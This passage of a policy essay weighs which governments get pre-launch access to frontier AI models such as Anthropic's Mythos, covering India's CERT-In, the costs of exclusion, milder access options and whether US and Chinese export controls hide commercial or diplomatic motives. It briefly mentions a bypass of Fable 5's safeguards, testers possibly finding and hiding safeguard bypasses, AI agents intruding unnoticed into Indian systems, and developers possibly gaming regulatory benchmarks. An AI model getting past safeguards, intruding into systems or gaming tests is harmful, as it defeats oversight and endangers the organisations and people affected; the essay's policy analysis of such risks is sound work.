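Officials described the substitutes in two different ways. On 3 July Krishnan said existing models could do about 60 to 70% of the testing exercise, according to IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026). Ten days later the same news agency reported that the substitutes had 60 to 70% of Mythos's capabilities. The first claim is about how much of the exercise India could complete, while the second would require a test comparing the models, and nobody named one.

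The difference matters because the missing capabilities may be the hardest ones. The open-weight Kimi K3 completed none of the browser attacks in AISI and CAISI's joint tests, while the best closed models succeeded about half the time. A model can do routine checks well and still miss the attacks a ministry should fear most.

Even on a generous reading, a 65% substitute gives much less than 65% protection. Suppose that Mythos would find 100 serious flaws in India's systems, and that CERT-In finds and fixes 65 of them with other models. An attacker with a model as good as Mythos then finds k of the original 100, more or less at random. The chance that at least one still works is about

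1 − 0.65^k

| Flaws the attacker finds | Chance that at least one still works |
|---|---|
| 1 | 35% |
| 3 | 73% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 99% |

These numbers are illustrative, and a real attacker might start with the easy flaws that CERT-In had already fixed. The dry run was still worth doing because it removed most of the flaws and trained the staff, but it was a poor reason to tell India it could do without Mythos.

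CERT-In had access by 3 November, about seven months after Anthropic's first partners. By then the delay had probably lost much of its security value. On Epoch AI's estimate of the lag in hacking, the best open-weight model already matched closed models from around the time Mythos Preview appeared, and anyone could download it. (CERT-In may have received a newer version of Mythos, in which case withholding it bought more.)

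Two weeks later, India, the United States and eight other countries signed a declaration on securing AI supply chains, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). There is no evidence that one was given in exchange for the other. But "trusted partner" has no published definition, and India became one through diplomacy rather than through any known inspection of CERT-In's security.

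Few countries in the Global South have that option. The United States has also signed "technology prosperity deals" with close partners Britain, Japan, South Korea and Sweden, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), which argues for one with Kenya. These deals are non-binding and cover research, technical standards and AI exports. A deal wouldn't give Kenya a testing account, but it would give Kenyan officials a point of contact.

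### What exclusion costs

Exclusion most directly harms the excluded governments by leaving them to defend against a model they have never seen, with less time to prepare. Nugraha argues that early warning and testing are concentrated among a few actors, while countries with weaker institutions may be among the first to suffer. That seems right, though much of the harm comes from the weak institutions and would remain even if those countries received the warnings.

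*Black October Gets Worse* (Pereira, 2026) reports that in October AI agents got into live Indian systems and reached confidential business records and personal data without the organisations noticing, and that CERT-In issued an alert. The wait for Mythos, which CERT-In could access only days later, is not clearly to blame, because countries with early access also had trouble that month. Organisations that fail to notice an intruder also need better monitoring more urgently than they need a more capable model.

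The wait probably did more harm to software that only India uses, such as the code behind Aadhaar, the national identity system, which covers more than a billion people. CERT-In has to check that code itself or hire someone to do it, and for several months it had to work without the best tool.

Another drawback is that excluded states look for alternatives. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* that the June order prompted proposals in India for a national AI fund of 500 billion rupees (about $5 billion) a year and calls to adopt open-source and Chinese models. The government began to plan AI infrastructure under domestic control to limit the damage from future restrictions, according to Kumar in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*. Some companies had already moved to Chinese models. The start-up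 Lindy switched all its Claude traffic to DeepSeek during the shutdown, and Chinese models took the top four places on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, according to Aishwarya Lakshmi T.

Most of this was a reaction to losing a commercial product overnight. A government that has never been able to test unreleased models is less likely to spend $5 billion a year in response to continued exclusion. Chinese models are also cheaper, so some customers would have left anyway. There is therefore strong evidence that sudden cut-offs push countries away, but weaker evidence that quietly excluding them from testing does.

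But when excluded governments do turn to other models, this undermines the security argument for excluding them. A government that uses Mythos on Anthropic's servers leaves a log of every request. If it runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers, neither Anthropic nor the US government can see what it does or cut it off. If it builds its own frontier model, there is one more set of dangerous weights to steal, even though the policy was meant to keep the number of holders small.

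### The case for starting slowly

The best reply is that there is no need to hurry. Even the most experienced organisations had serious accidents in the summer of 2026, and Anthropic has only just written its rules for outside testers. It makes sense to try those rules with a few testers before inviting twenty more. On this view, asking Kenya to wait until someone knows how to give outside testers access safely does not imply that Kenya is untrustworthy.

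A calculation with invented probabilities supports the reply. Suppose a new tester has a 10% chance of a serious accident in its first year under today's rules, and a 2% chance if it starts a year later, once the rules have improved. Admitting ten governments now gives one expected accident in their first years. Admitting two now and eight a year later gives 0.36 expected accidents (2 × 0.10 + 8 × 0.02), but eight governments go a year without tests.

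CERT-In seems to share this caution. Ministry sources said it would start with experiments and proceed slowly, because "the cure should not be worse than the problem", according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos*. CERT-In could experiment slowly because it had an account, whereas a government without one learns nothing from waiting.

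The argument for a slow start is good, and it probably justifies limiting autonomous hacking tests to a handful of experienced institutes for now. But it concerns how many testers to have and how soon, not which governments should go first. If there is room for two newcomers, one could be Kenya, which has worked with other safety institutes and could test models in Kiswahili. The limit also needs an end date or a standard that applicants can meet, because otherwise a developer could exclude them indefinitely by calling the rules immature.

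### Would something milder do?

Anyone who wants to refuse a government all access has to show that every more limited form of access would still leave too large a leak. It is therefore useful to compare the leaks that would remain, regardless of how each government ranks as an ally.

| Measure | Leak that remains | Would it rule out any of the four countries? |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access, safeguards on | Some copying through answers, and any ways past the safeguards that testers find | Probably not |
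| Hosted access, safeguards reduced | Dangerous answers and newly found flaws | Probably the Emirates, unless conditions are strict |
| Supervised joint test | What the visitors see and remember | No |
| Shared results | The results themselves | No, if they leave out unfixed flaws |

Giving a government hosted access with safeguards on poses little security risk before an ordinary launch, because the developer can limit queries and the public will soon have the same product. The remaining risk is that a tester finds a way past the safeguards and doesn't report it. AISI's testers could do the same, and the developer can search its logs for successful bypasses.

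Access to a model with reduced safeguards leaks enough information that the government's record matters. A state that has hacked dissidents might save attack code the model writes, and logging its use would not recover that code. A developer could reasonably refuse to give the United Arab Emirates this version of the model, or allow only tests based on old flaws. The evidence against India and Kenya is thinner and mostly concerns their police and intelligence services, so a developer could work with a civilian cyber agency that has to report the flaws it finds.

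In a supervised joint test, an experienced institute would control access to the model. Kenyan officials might spend a week with AISI, describe the kind of hospital network they want to protect and watch the model attack a copy of it. They couldn't send thousands of queries to train a rival model, and AISI could hide the attack code and show them only which defences failed. The remaining risk would be what the officials remember from the test. Australia's memorandum shows that Anthropic will agree to joint evaluations with a government outside the usual two.

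Joint tests can also expose an excluded government's sensitive information to its testing partner. To get a useful answer, Kenya would have to tell a British institute where its hospitals are weak, and British intelligence services might obtain that information. Defensive use of Mythos carries a similar risk, since an agency may have to send its private code to an American company. This may be part of what CERT-In meant when it said it would "slowly route" anything it wanted to test. The excluded governments, not the developer, would have to decide whether that risk is worth taking.

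Sharing only test results risks leaking the least. A government could learn before a launch that a new model is much better at breaking into a certain type of server, and which updates to install first. If the report leaves out attack code and unfixed flaws, someone who stole it would gain mostly commercial information that loses its value on launch day. The government has to trust whoever ran the tests, and can't ask about systems that only it uses. But even the Emirates could receive such a report without much danger to anyone else.

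None of these measures gives a government its own copy of a model, and the security case for refusing to provide one holds up well. It also applies to Switzerland, where hackers were in the state arms company's network for more than a year.

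## Do security arguments mask other motives?

Governments that lose access to American models often suspect that security isn't the real reason. That suspicion is hard to test, partly because people use the word "pretext" to mean several different things.

A pretext is a stated reason that doesn't explain the measure. If officials say they are restricting a model because of hackers, but would have imposed the same restriction without that worry, the concern about hackers is a pretext. Officials have mixed motives if they do worry about hackers but also like what the restriction does for American companies. A government may also openly declare a national interest, for example by saying that it limits exports to stay ahead of its rivals. That may be selfish, but it isn't a pretext, because the government has given its actual reason.

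Mixed motives are normal in this field. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson and Kerr 2021) describes the balance between security and export competitiveness as a problem that Congress and presidents have faced for decades. Showing that an official had another motive therefore does little to prove that the security argument was a pretext. A critic has to show that security made no difference to the official's decision.

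### Three tests

Outsiders can't read officials' minds, but they can examine what officials did.

- Fit: would someone who cared only about security choose this measure? BIS's demand for guards and alarms around model weights passes easily. Its refusal to let a Swiss agency qualify by meeting the same conditions is harder to explain.
- Consistency: does the government treat like cases alike? If two countries would guard the weights equally well and only one may have them, something other than theft is deciding the matter.
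- Response: does the restriction end when someone deals with the risk, or when someone strikes a bargain? A repaired safeguard points to security, and a lower tariff on American goods points to trade.

A measure can fail any of these tests for innocent reasons. Officials in a hurry choose clumsy measures. Secret intelligence can justify treating two countries differently even when they look alike to outsiders. A bargain can also reduce the risk if it leads to better security. The failures tend to occur together, since one rushed decision by honest officials could fail all three tests. Three failures are therefore weaker evidence of other motives than they seem.

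It also helps to ask what each suspected motive would lead someone to do. The same person might treat a copy of the weights and a hosted test quite differently:

| Motive | Request for a copy of the weights | Request for a hosted test before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a technological lead | Refuse rivals, and anyone who might leak to them | Refuse mainly governments with a frontier developer to help |
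| Sell American technology | Refuse, since a customer with a copy may stop paying | Agree, since a tester may become a customer |
| Gain leverage over other states | Refuse until they offer something | Refuse until they offer something |
| Put pressure on one company | Block that company's exports | Block that company's testers |
| Save the developer trouble | Refuse | Refuse testers who take up time or ask awkward questions |

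### Staying ahead

American officials have little need to hide a wish to stay ahead of China when they restrict a model, because Congress treats technological leadership as part of national security. Under the statement of policy for export controls in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, national security requires the United States to "maintain its leadership" in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing, and American companies must be competitive in global markets.

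But Congress mainly used leadership as a reason for restraint. Under the same paragraph, officials must keep checking whether controls harm American leadership and must avoid harming it. In other paragraphs, Congress limited controls to what is necessary for security or foreign policy, and warned that one country's controls tend to work less well on items widely available abroad. The June order is hard to reconcile with that warning if Anthropic was right that a Chinese model could find the same flaws as Fable 5.

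Officials do talk about keeping the US lead in AI. When the Bureau of Industry and Security abandoned the diffusion rule, it promised to "maintain global AI dominance" (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The official who defended the request to hold models back from AISI in September 2026 gave as one reason that the developers are "American companies", which comes close to openly declaring national interest as a motive.

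Still, the desire to stay ahead is a poor explanation for shutting out foreign testers. Britain gets no closer to building a frontier model when AISI attacks one on Anthropic's servers. The June order also took two of America's best models off the market, an odd step for a government trying to keep its lead. David Sacks, who had backed the government's account of the Fable 5 dispute, warned later that month that restricting access to American models put Trump's strategy for beating China at risk, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. A venture capitalist told Axios that the limits were "hugely bearish" for investors.

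### Selling American technology

The US government openly promotes AI exports. In July 2025 Trump signed an order to encourage sales of complete packages of American AI technology abroad. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the resulting programme's stated aim is to strengthen American leadership through those sales. This motive would normally widen access, so it explains why BIS dropped the diffusion rule much better than why BIS wrote it.

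Most of the commercial criticism of the rule accused BIS of hurting American sales. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) concentrates on the limits for chips. Under those limits, an approved cloud company from a listed country could put at most 25% of its AI computing power outside the listed countries, and at most 7% in any single country there. Such a company would probably fill three large markets first:

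3 × 7% = 21%

That would leave nearly 150 other middle-tier countries to share 4% of its computing power. India and Brazil might do fairly well, but Kenya probably wouldn't. Brookings expected countries such as Brazil, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates to invest in ways to bypass American suppliers.

The Secretariat's *Behind New US AI Diffusion Rules*, by an economist in New Delhi, quotes similar complaints from Nvidia and Microsoft. Nvidia's vice-president, Ned Finkle, objected that officials had drafted the rule in secret and without proper legislative review. Microsoft's Brad Smith compared the danger to what had happened in 5G mobile networks, where Chinese suppliers had spread quickly, and said the rule would get in the way of reducing the US trade deficit.

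A seller of American technology might favour restrictions if the resulting shortage raised prices for a few approved sellers. Brookings predicted that this would happen, and that the approved companies would then press officials to protect their position. But a prediction about the rule's effects doesn't show what BIS wanted. Microsoft opposed the rule, although it was surely among the companies most likely to benefit.

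Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) argues that the 7% limit would have done little for national security because the 25% limit and the security requirements already provided most of the protection. If that is right, the 7% limit fails the test of fit. But it is hard to see who would have made money from it. BIS may have wanted to stop any one foreign country from hosting too much American computing power, perhaps in case the host government seized it. In that case, BIS would still have been sincere about security, even though the limit was excessive.

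A commentary in the American newsletter From the New World applies the commercial objection to weights as well as chips. It argues that American companies need to run and adapt models near their customers, in cities such as Nairobi, Jakarta and Bogotá, and that China would take those markets if they couldn't. This seems overstated for weights, since the rule let an American company keep its weights in a secure data centre in Nairobi. The argument also concerns American losses in Kenya, which may differ from those of Kenyans.

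### Leverage over other states

Carnegie thinks the designers of the diffusion rule were balancing three aims, which it calls control, promotion and leverage. Control meant keeping the largest computing clusters and most powerful models in the United States and a few close allies. Promotion meant letting most ordinary sales go ahead. Leverage meant using AI exports to persuade undecided countries to adopt American standards and protections.

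On this reading, BIS had mixed motives for the AI diffusion rule and didn't hide them well, if it tried to, so it would be wrong to call the whole rule a pretext. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025) describes a framework meant to promote AI's economic and social benefits while protecting American security and foreign policy interests. BIS also openly used chip quotas as leverage, offering larger ones to governments that gave security assurances.

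The list of trusted countries looks harder to justify on security grounds. Carnegie names Israel, Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and much of Eastern Europe among the partners that BIS left out, and judges that they posed low risks of smuggling and bad governance. Carnegie may be wrong about a particular country, but this is useful evidence of inconsistency because Carnegie wanted to keep a system of tiers and was not trying to discredit the idea.

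The lack of published criteria also suggests motives beyond preventing theft. The economist in The Secretariat thought that such a poorly defined list could be a "wonderful tool for carrot-and-stick diplomacy". Carnegie made much the same point approvingly. It advised the Trump administration to tell countries that they could move up a tier, but saw no need to specify the required reforms, since some vagueness would preserve bargaining power. Someone who cared only about preventing theft would tell Poland exactly which security problems to fix.

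Whether a bargain over model access serves security depends on what the other government gives in return. Carnegie's suggestions for India include lowering trade barriers, buying American oil and gas in place of Russian, and acting against chip smuggling. Only the action against smuggling makes American technology less likely to end up with the wrong people. Buying American gas would not make India's agencies any better at guarding a model. Carnegie's suggestion that the Gulf states stop investing in Chinese AI and chips falls somewhere in between.

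Not everyone who has to bargain for access to US technology objects to doing so. Raj Shekhar, who works on responsible AI for the Indian industry body Nasscom, accepted controls on China and on countries that help it evade them, provided there was evidence against each country. He thought that restricting about 150 countries at once without such evidence showed "unchecked paranoia". But he also suggested that Washington could ask for data, lower tariffs or fewer purchases from China in return for access, and he seemed content for India to make such concessions.

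The Fudan analysis calls Biden's rule "largely defensive" and the measures of Trump's second term more aggressive and transactional. A Chinese university might be expected to take this view, but there is other evidence for it. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a Reuters report about a draft letter from the US State Department. The letter would tell dozens of countries that they couldn't belong to an American-led AI coalition if they also joined China's AI framework.

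A defender could fairly worry that a country in China's framework is more likely to pass model weights on to China. But joining a diplomatic group is weak evidence of what a country's cyber agency would do with a testing account, and no evidence of how the agency stores its passwords. If the United States applied such a letter to model access, a government could lose that access without becoming any less secure.

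There is still no public evidence that the United States has traded access to a model for another government's concession, even in India's case. A desire for leverage is a plausible reason for keeping the criteria vague, but it is speculative to explain any particular refusal that way.

### Pressure on one company

The June order invites the most suspicion because it named a single company. It fits its security rationale poorly, since it treated British testers the same as Russian officials, and it is inconsistent, since it did not cover comparable models.

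The inconsistency became less striking once the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. A campaign against Anthropic would probably not have included its main competitor, although Anthropic received an order rather than a request.

It is hard to tell why the restrictions ended. When Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 back for some users, he wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios. Fable 5 came back after Anthropic built a filter against the bypass, which suggests that security mattered. But Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* reports that in July Mythos was still limited to selected American organisations, although the original complaint had been about Fable's safeguards.

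Anthropic promised American agencies early access and staff help. Neither did anything to repair a filter, so the order probably ended because of a bargain as well as a repair.

The bargain wasn't necessarily improper. Early testing by American agencies is itself a security aim, and the bypass may have led officials to want more of it. Most likely, officials were worried about Fable 5 and also wanted more say over Anthropic's later models. The public evidence doesn't show that they wanted to hurt Anthropic for its own sake.

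### What developers might want

Developers may also have other motives when they cite security as a reason not to let another government test their models. A company might want to protect trade secrets, save its engineers' time or avoid a tester who could embarrass it. This concern is mostly about future refusals, since no developer is known to have turned down a Global South government on security grounds.

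Protecting trade secrets is a legitimate aim, but like the espionage argument, it is a much better reason to withhold a model's internals than to refuse ordinary hosted access shortly before launch.

Staff time may matter more than anyone admits. Suppose each government tester needs two engineers for three weeks, and twenty governments want to test each new model:

20 × 2 × 3 = 120 weeks of engineers' time per model

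Those figures are invented, but a company racing to launch a product would notice a cost of that size. A government could find out whether cost was the real objection by offering to pay for the engineers, or to share one test with several other governments, and seeing whether the developer still refused.

A developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny would prefer testers who keep quiet and use predictable tests. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI start-up, told Axios that AI companies might try to "game" the benchmarks used to regulate them, which is easier when few people write the tests. But OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly let AISI attack their models and publish unflattering results, and Anthropic has called for stronger safeguards as models improve. This record counts against the suspicion that they want to avoid scrutiny, although a company that accepts one demanding tester could still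 fear having a dozen.

Developers could give any of these reasons openly. "We don't have enough engineers" is a respectable answer to a ministry in Nairobi, and more useful than a vague reference to security, because the ministry can do something about a staffing shortage.

### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. China is a useful comparison with the United States because its government has different companies to protect and different rivals.

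The draft would ban the export of some technologies, including AI that generates and alters malicious code, and require a licence for others. According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article in a Chinese news magazine, the core technology of a large model would need a licence if the model met any one of three conditions: at least 10^26 training operations, at least 2 trillion parameters (weights), or a place among the ten most capable models in the world. BIS chose the same threshold for training operations in 2025.

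In an interview published by 央视新闻 as *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the commerce ministry's spokesperson said that setting up a restricted model on computers abroad would count as an export, but letting foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface would not. A Chinese company could automatically get a licence to put the model on its own cloud servers abroad, where the ministry thinks the risk is easier to control.

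| | US diffusion rule, 2025 | US order, June 2026 | China's draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models affected | Closed-weight models above 10^26 operations | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Models above 10^26 operations or 2 trillion parameters, or in the world's top ten |
| Copy abroad | Licence, except for the US and 18 partners | Licence | Licence, automatic in some lower-risk cases |
| Foreign use on the developer's servers | Open | Licence | Open |
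| Weights already published | Exempt | Not relevant | Exempt |
| Sorting of countries | Three tiers | None | Help for members of one organisation |

The exemption for published weights matters a lot in China, where many leading developers publish theirs. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both exceed 2 trillion parameters but would be exempt because they have open versions. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is also above the threshold but would not be exempt, because it is closed. A Kenyan agency would therefore need Beijing's permission to get its own copy of ERNIE, but could query it without permission. The spokesperson didn't discuss unreleased models.

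In July, Chinese officials talked with companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance about limiting overseas access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) gave national security and keeping control of cutting-edge technology as the reasons for the talks.

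The draft's ban on exporting malicious-code technology fits a security aim well, but other parts look more commercial. The same list covers 12 solar technologies and would ban exports of some techniques for making perovskite solar cells, a field in which Chinese companies lead the world. The ministry says that solar technology has military and space uses, which is true but seems a weak reason to restrict exports of manufacturing techniques.

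Chinese officials also wanted to stop important technologies from coming under Western ownership, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026), citing the Financial Times. The start-up Manus built an AI agent in China, moved to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese regulators blocked the sale in April 2026, and 荣 thinks the case did much to shape the new controls.

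People in China have openly given other motives for the country's draft export controls, so the security argument is not a pretext. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), Cui Fan, a professor of international business, said the list protects the country's economic and technological interests and stops others from having its best technologies "cherry-picked". An analyst quoted in PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) saw the draft as a response to Western countries' own demands for control over key technologies. The ministry also plans to remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced. That is consistent with protecting a technological lead, but also with protecting security, since there is little point in restricting what everyone already has.

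The ministry is less convincing when it says that the controls aren't aimed at any particular country. It also promises members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body China launched, extra help with exports they need for training and technology sharing. It presents this as support for the Global South, and some members may benefit a great deal. But membership has no bearing on how well a government ministry can guard a model.

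Both countries' written rules control copies and leave hosted use open, which suggests that the distinction has a real basis in security. A company seeking profit would make the same distinction, however, because hosted access earns money and keeps customers dependent, while a customer with a copy may no longer need the company. AsiaOne notes that the distinction could let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad. So the rules fit the security aim well in both countries, but that doesn't rule out a commercial motive.

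### When motives matter

A self-interested person can still make a good argument, because the speaker's motive doesn't affect whether the premises are true or the conclusion follows. Anthropic gains if its Chinese competitors lose access to chips, but its records of 24,000 fraudulent accounts are still evidence of distillation. Nvidia wants to sell chips and may still be right that a particular rule does nothing for security. Stolen weights would be just as dangerous if every official who warned about them owned shares in an American AI company.

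This reply works when outsiders can check the premises themselves. For example, anyone with access to the models can repeat a test of whether a cheaper model writes the same exploit as Fable 5, and learn the answer without knowing what Lutnick or Anthropic wanted.

It works less well when the evidence is secret. Outsiders then have to decide how much an official's word is worth, and that depends partly on what the official stands to gain. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that a model poses some serious danger. If the danger is real, officials will announce it 90% of the time. If it isn't, they will announce it anyway with probability f. After an announcement, the chance that the danger is real is

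0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × f)

Officials with nothing to gain might raise a false alarm 10% of the time, which gives 79%. Officials who benefit from the restriction might do so 60% of the time, and then the answer is only 39%. The officials say exactly the same thing in both cases. (The probabilities are invented, and a false alarm could be an honest mistake.)

This applies to the diffusion rule's list of countries and to the June order, because officials explained neither. Some outsiders have to take more on trust than others. Britain shares a great deal of intelligence with the United States and can ask to see the evidence. Kenya probably can't, so it has more reason to care about American motives even though it has fewer ways to find out what they are.

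Officials can make their motives matter less without publishing secrets. They could show the evidence to members of Congress with security clearance, or to a third government that both sides trust. They could also state in advance what a country has to do to get access, and then keep to those terms. Congress has already said that the export control system must be "transparent, predictable, and timely", and investors and executives told Axios that they wanted clear rules too. But officials would lose some of the bargaining power that Carnegie wanted to keep, since a government that has met a published standard no longer has to offer anything else.
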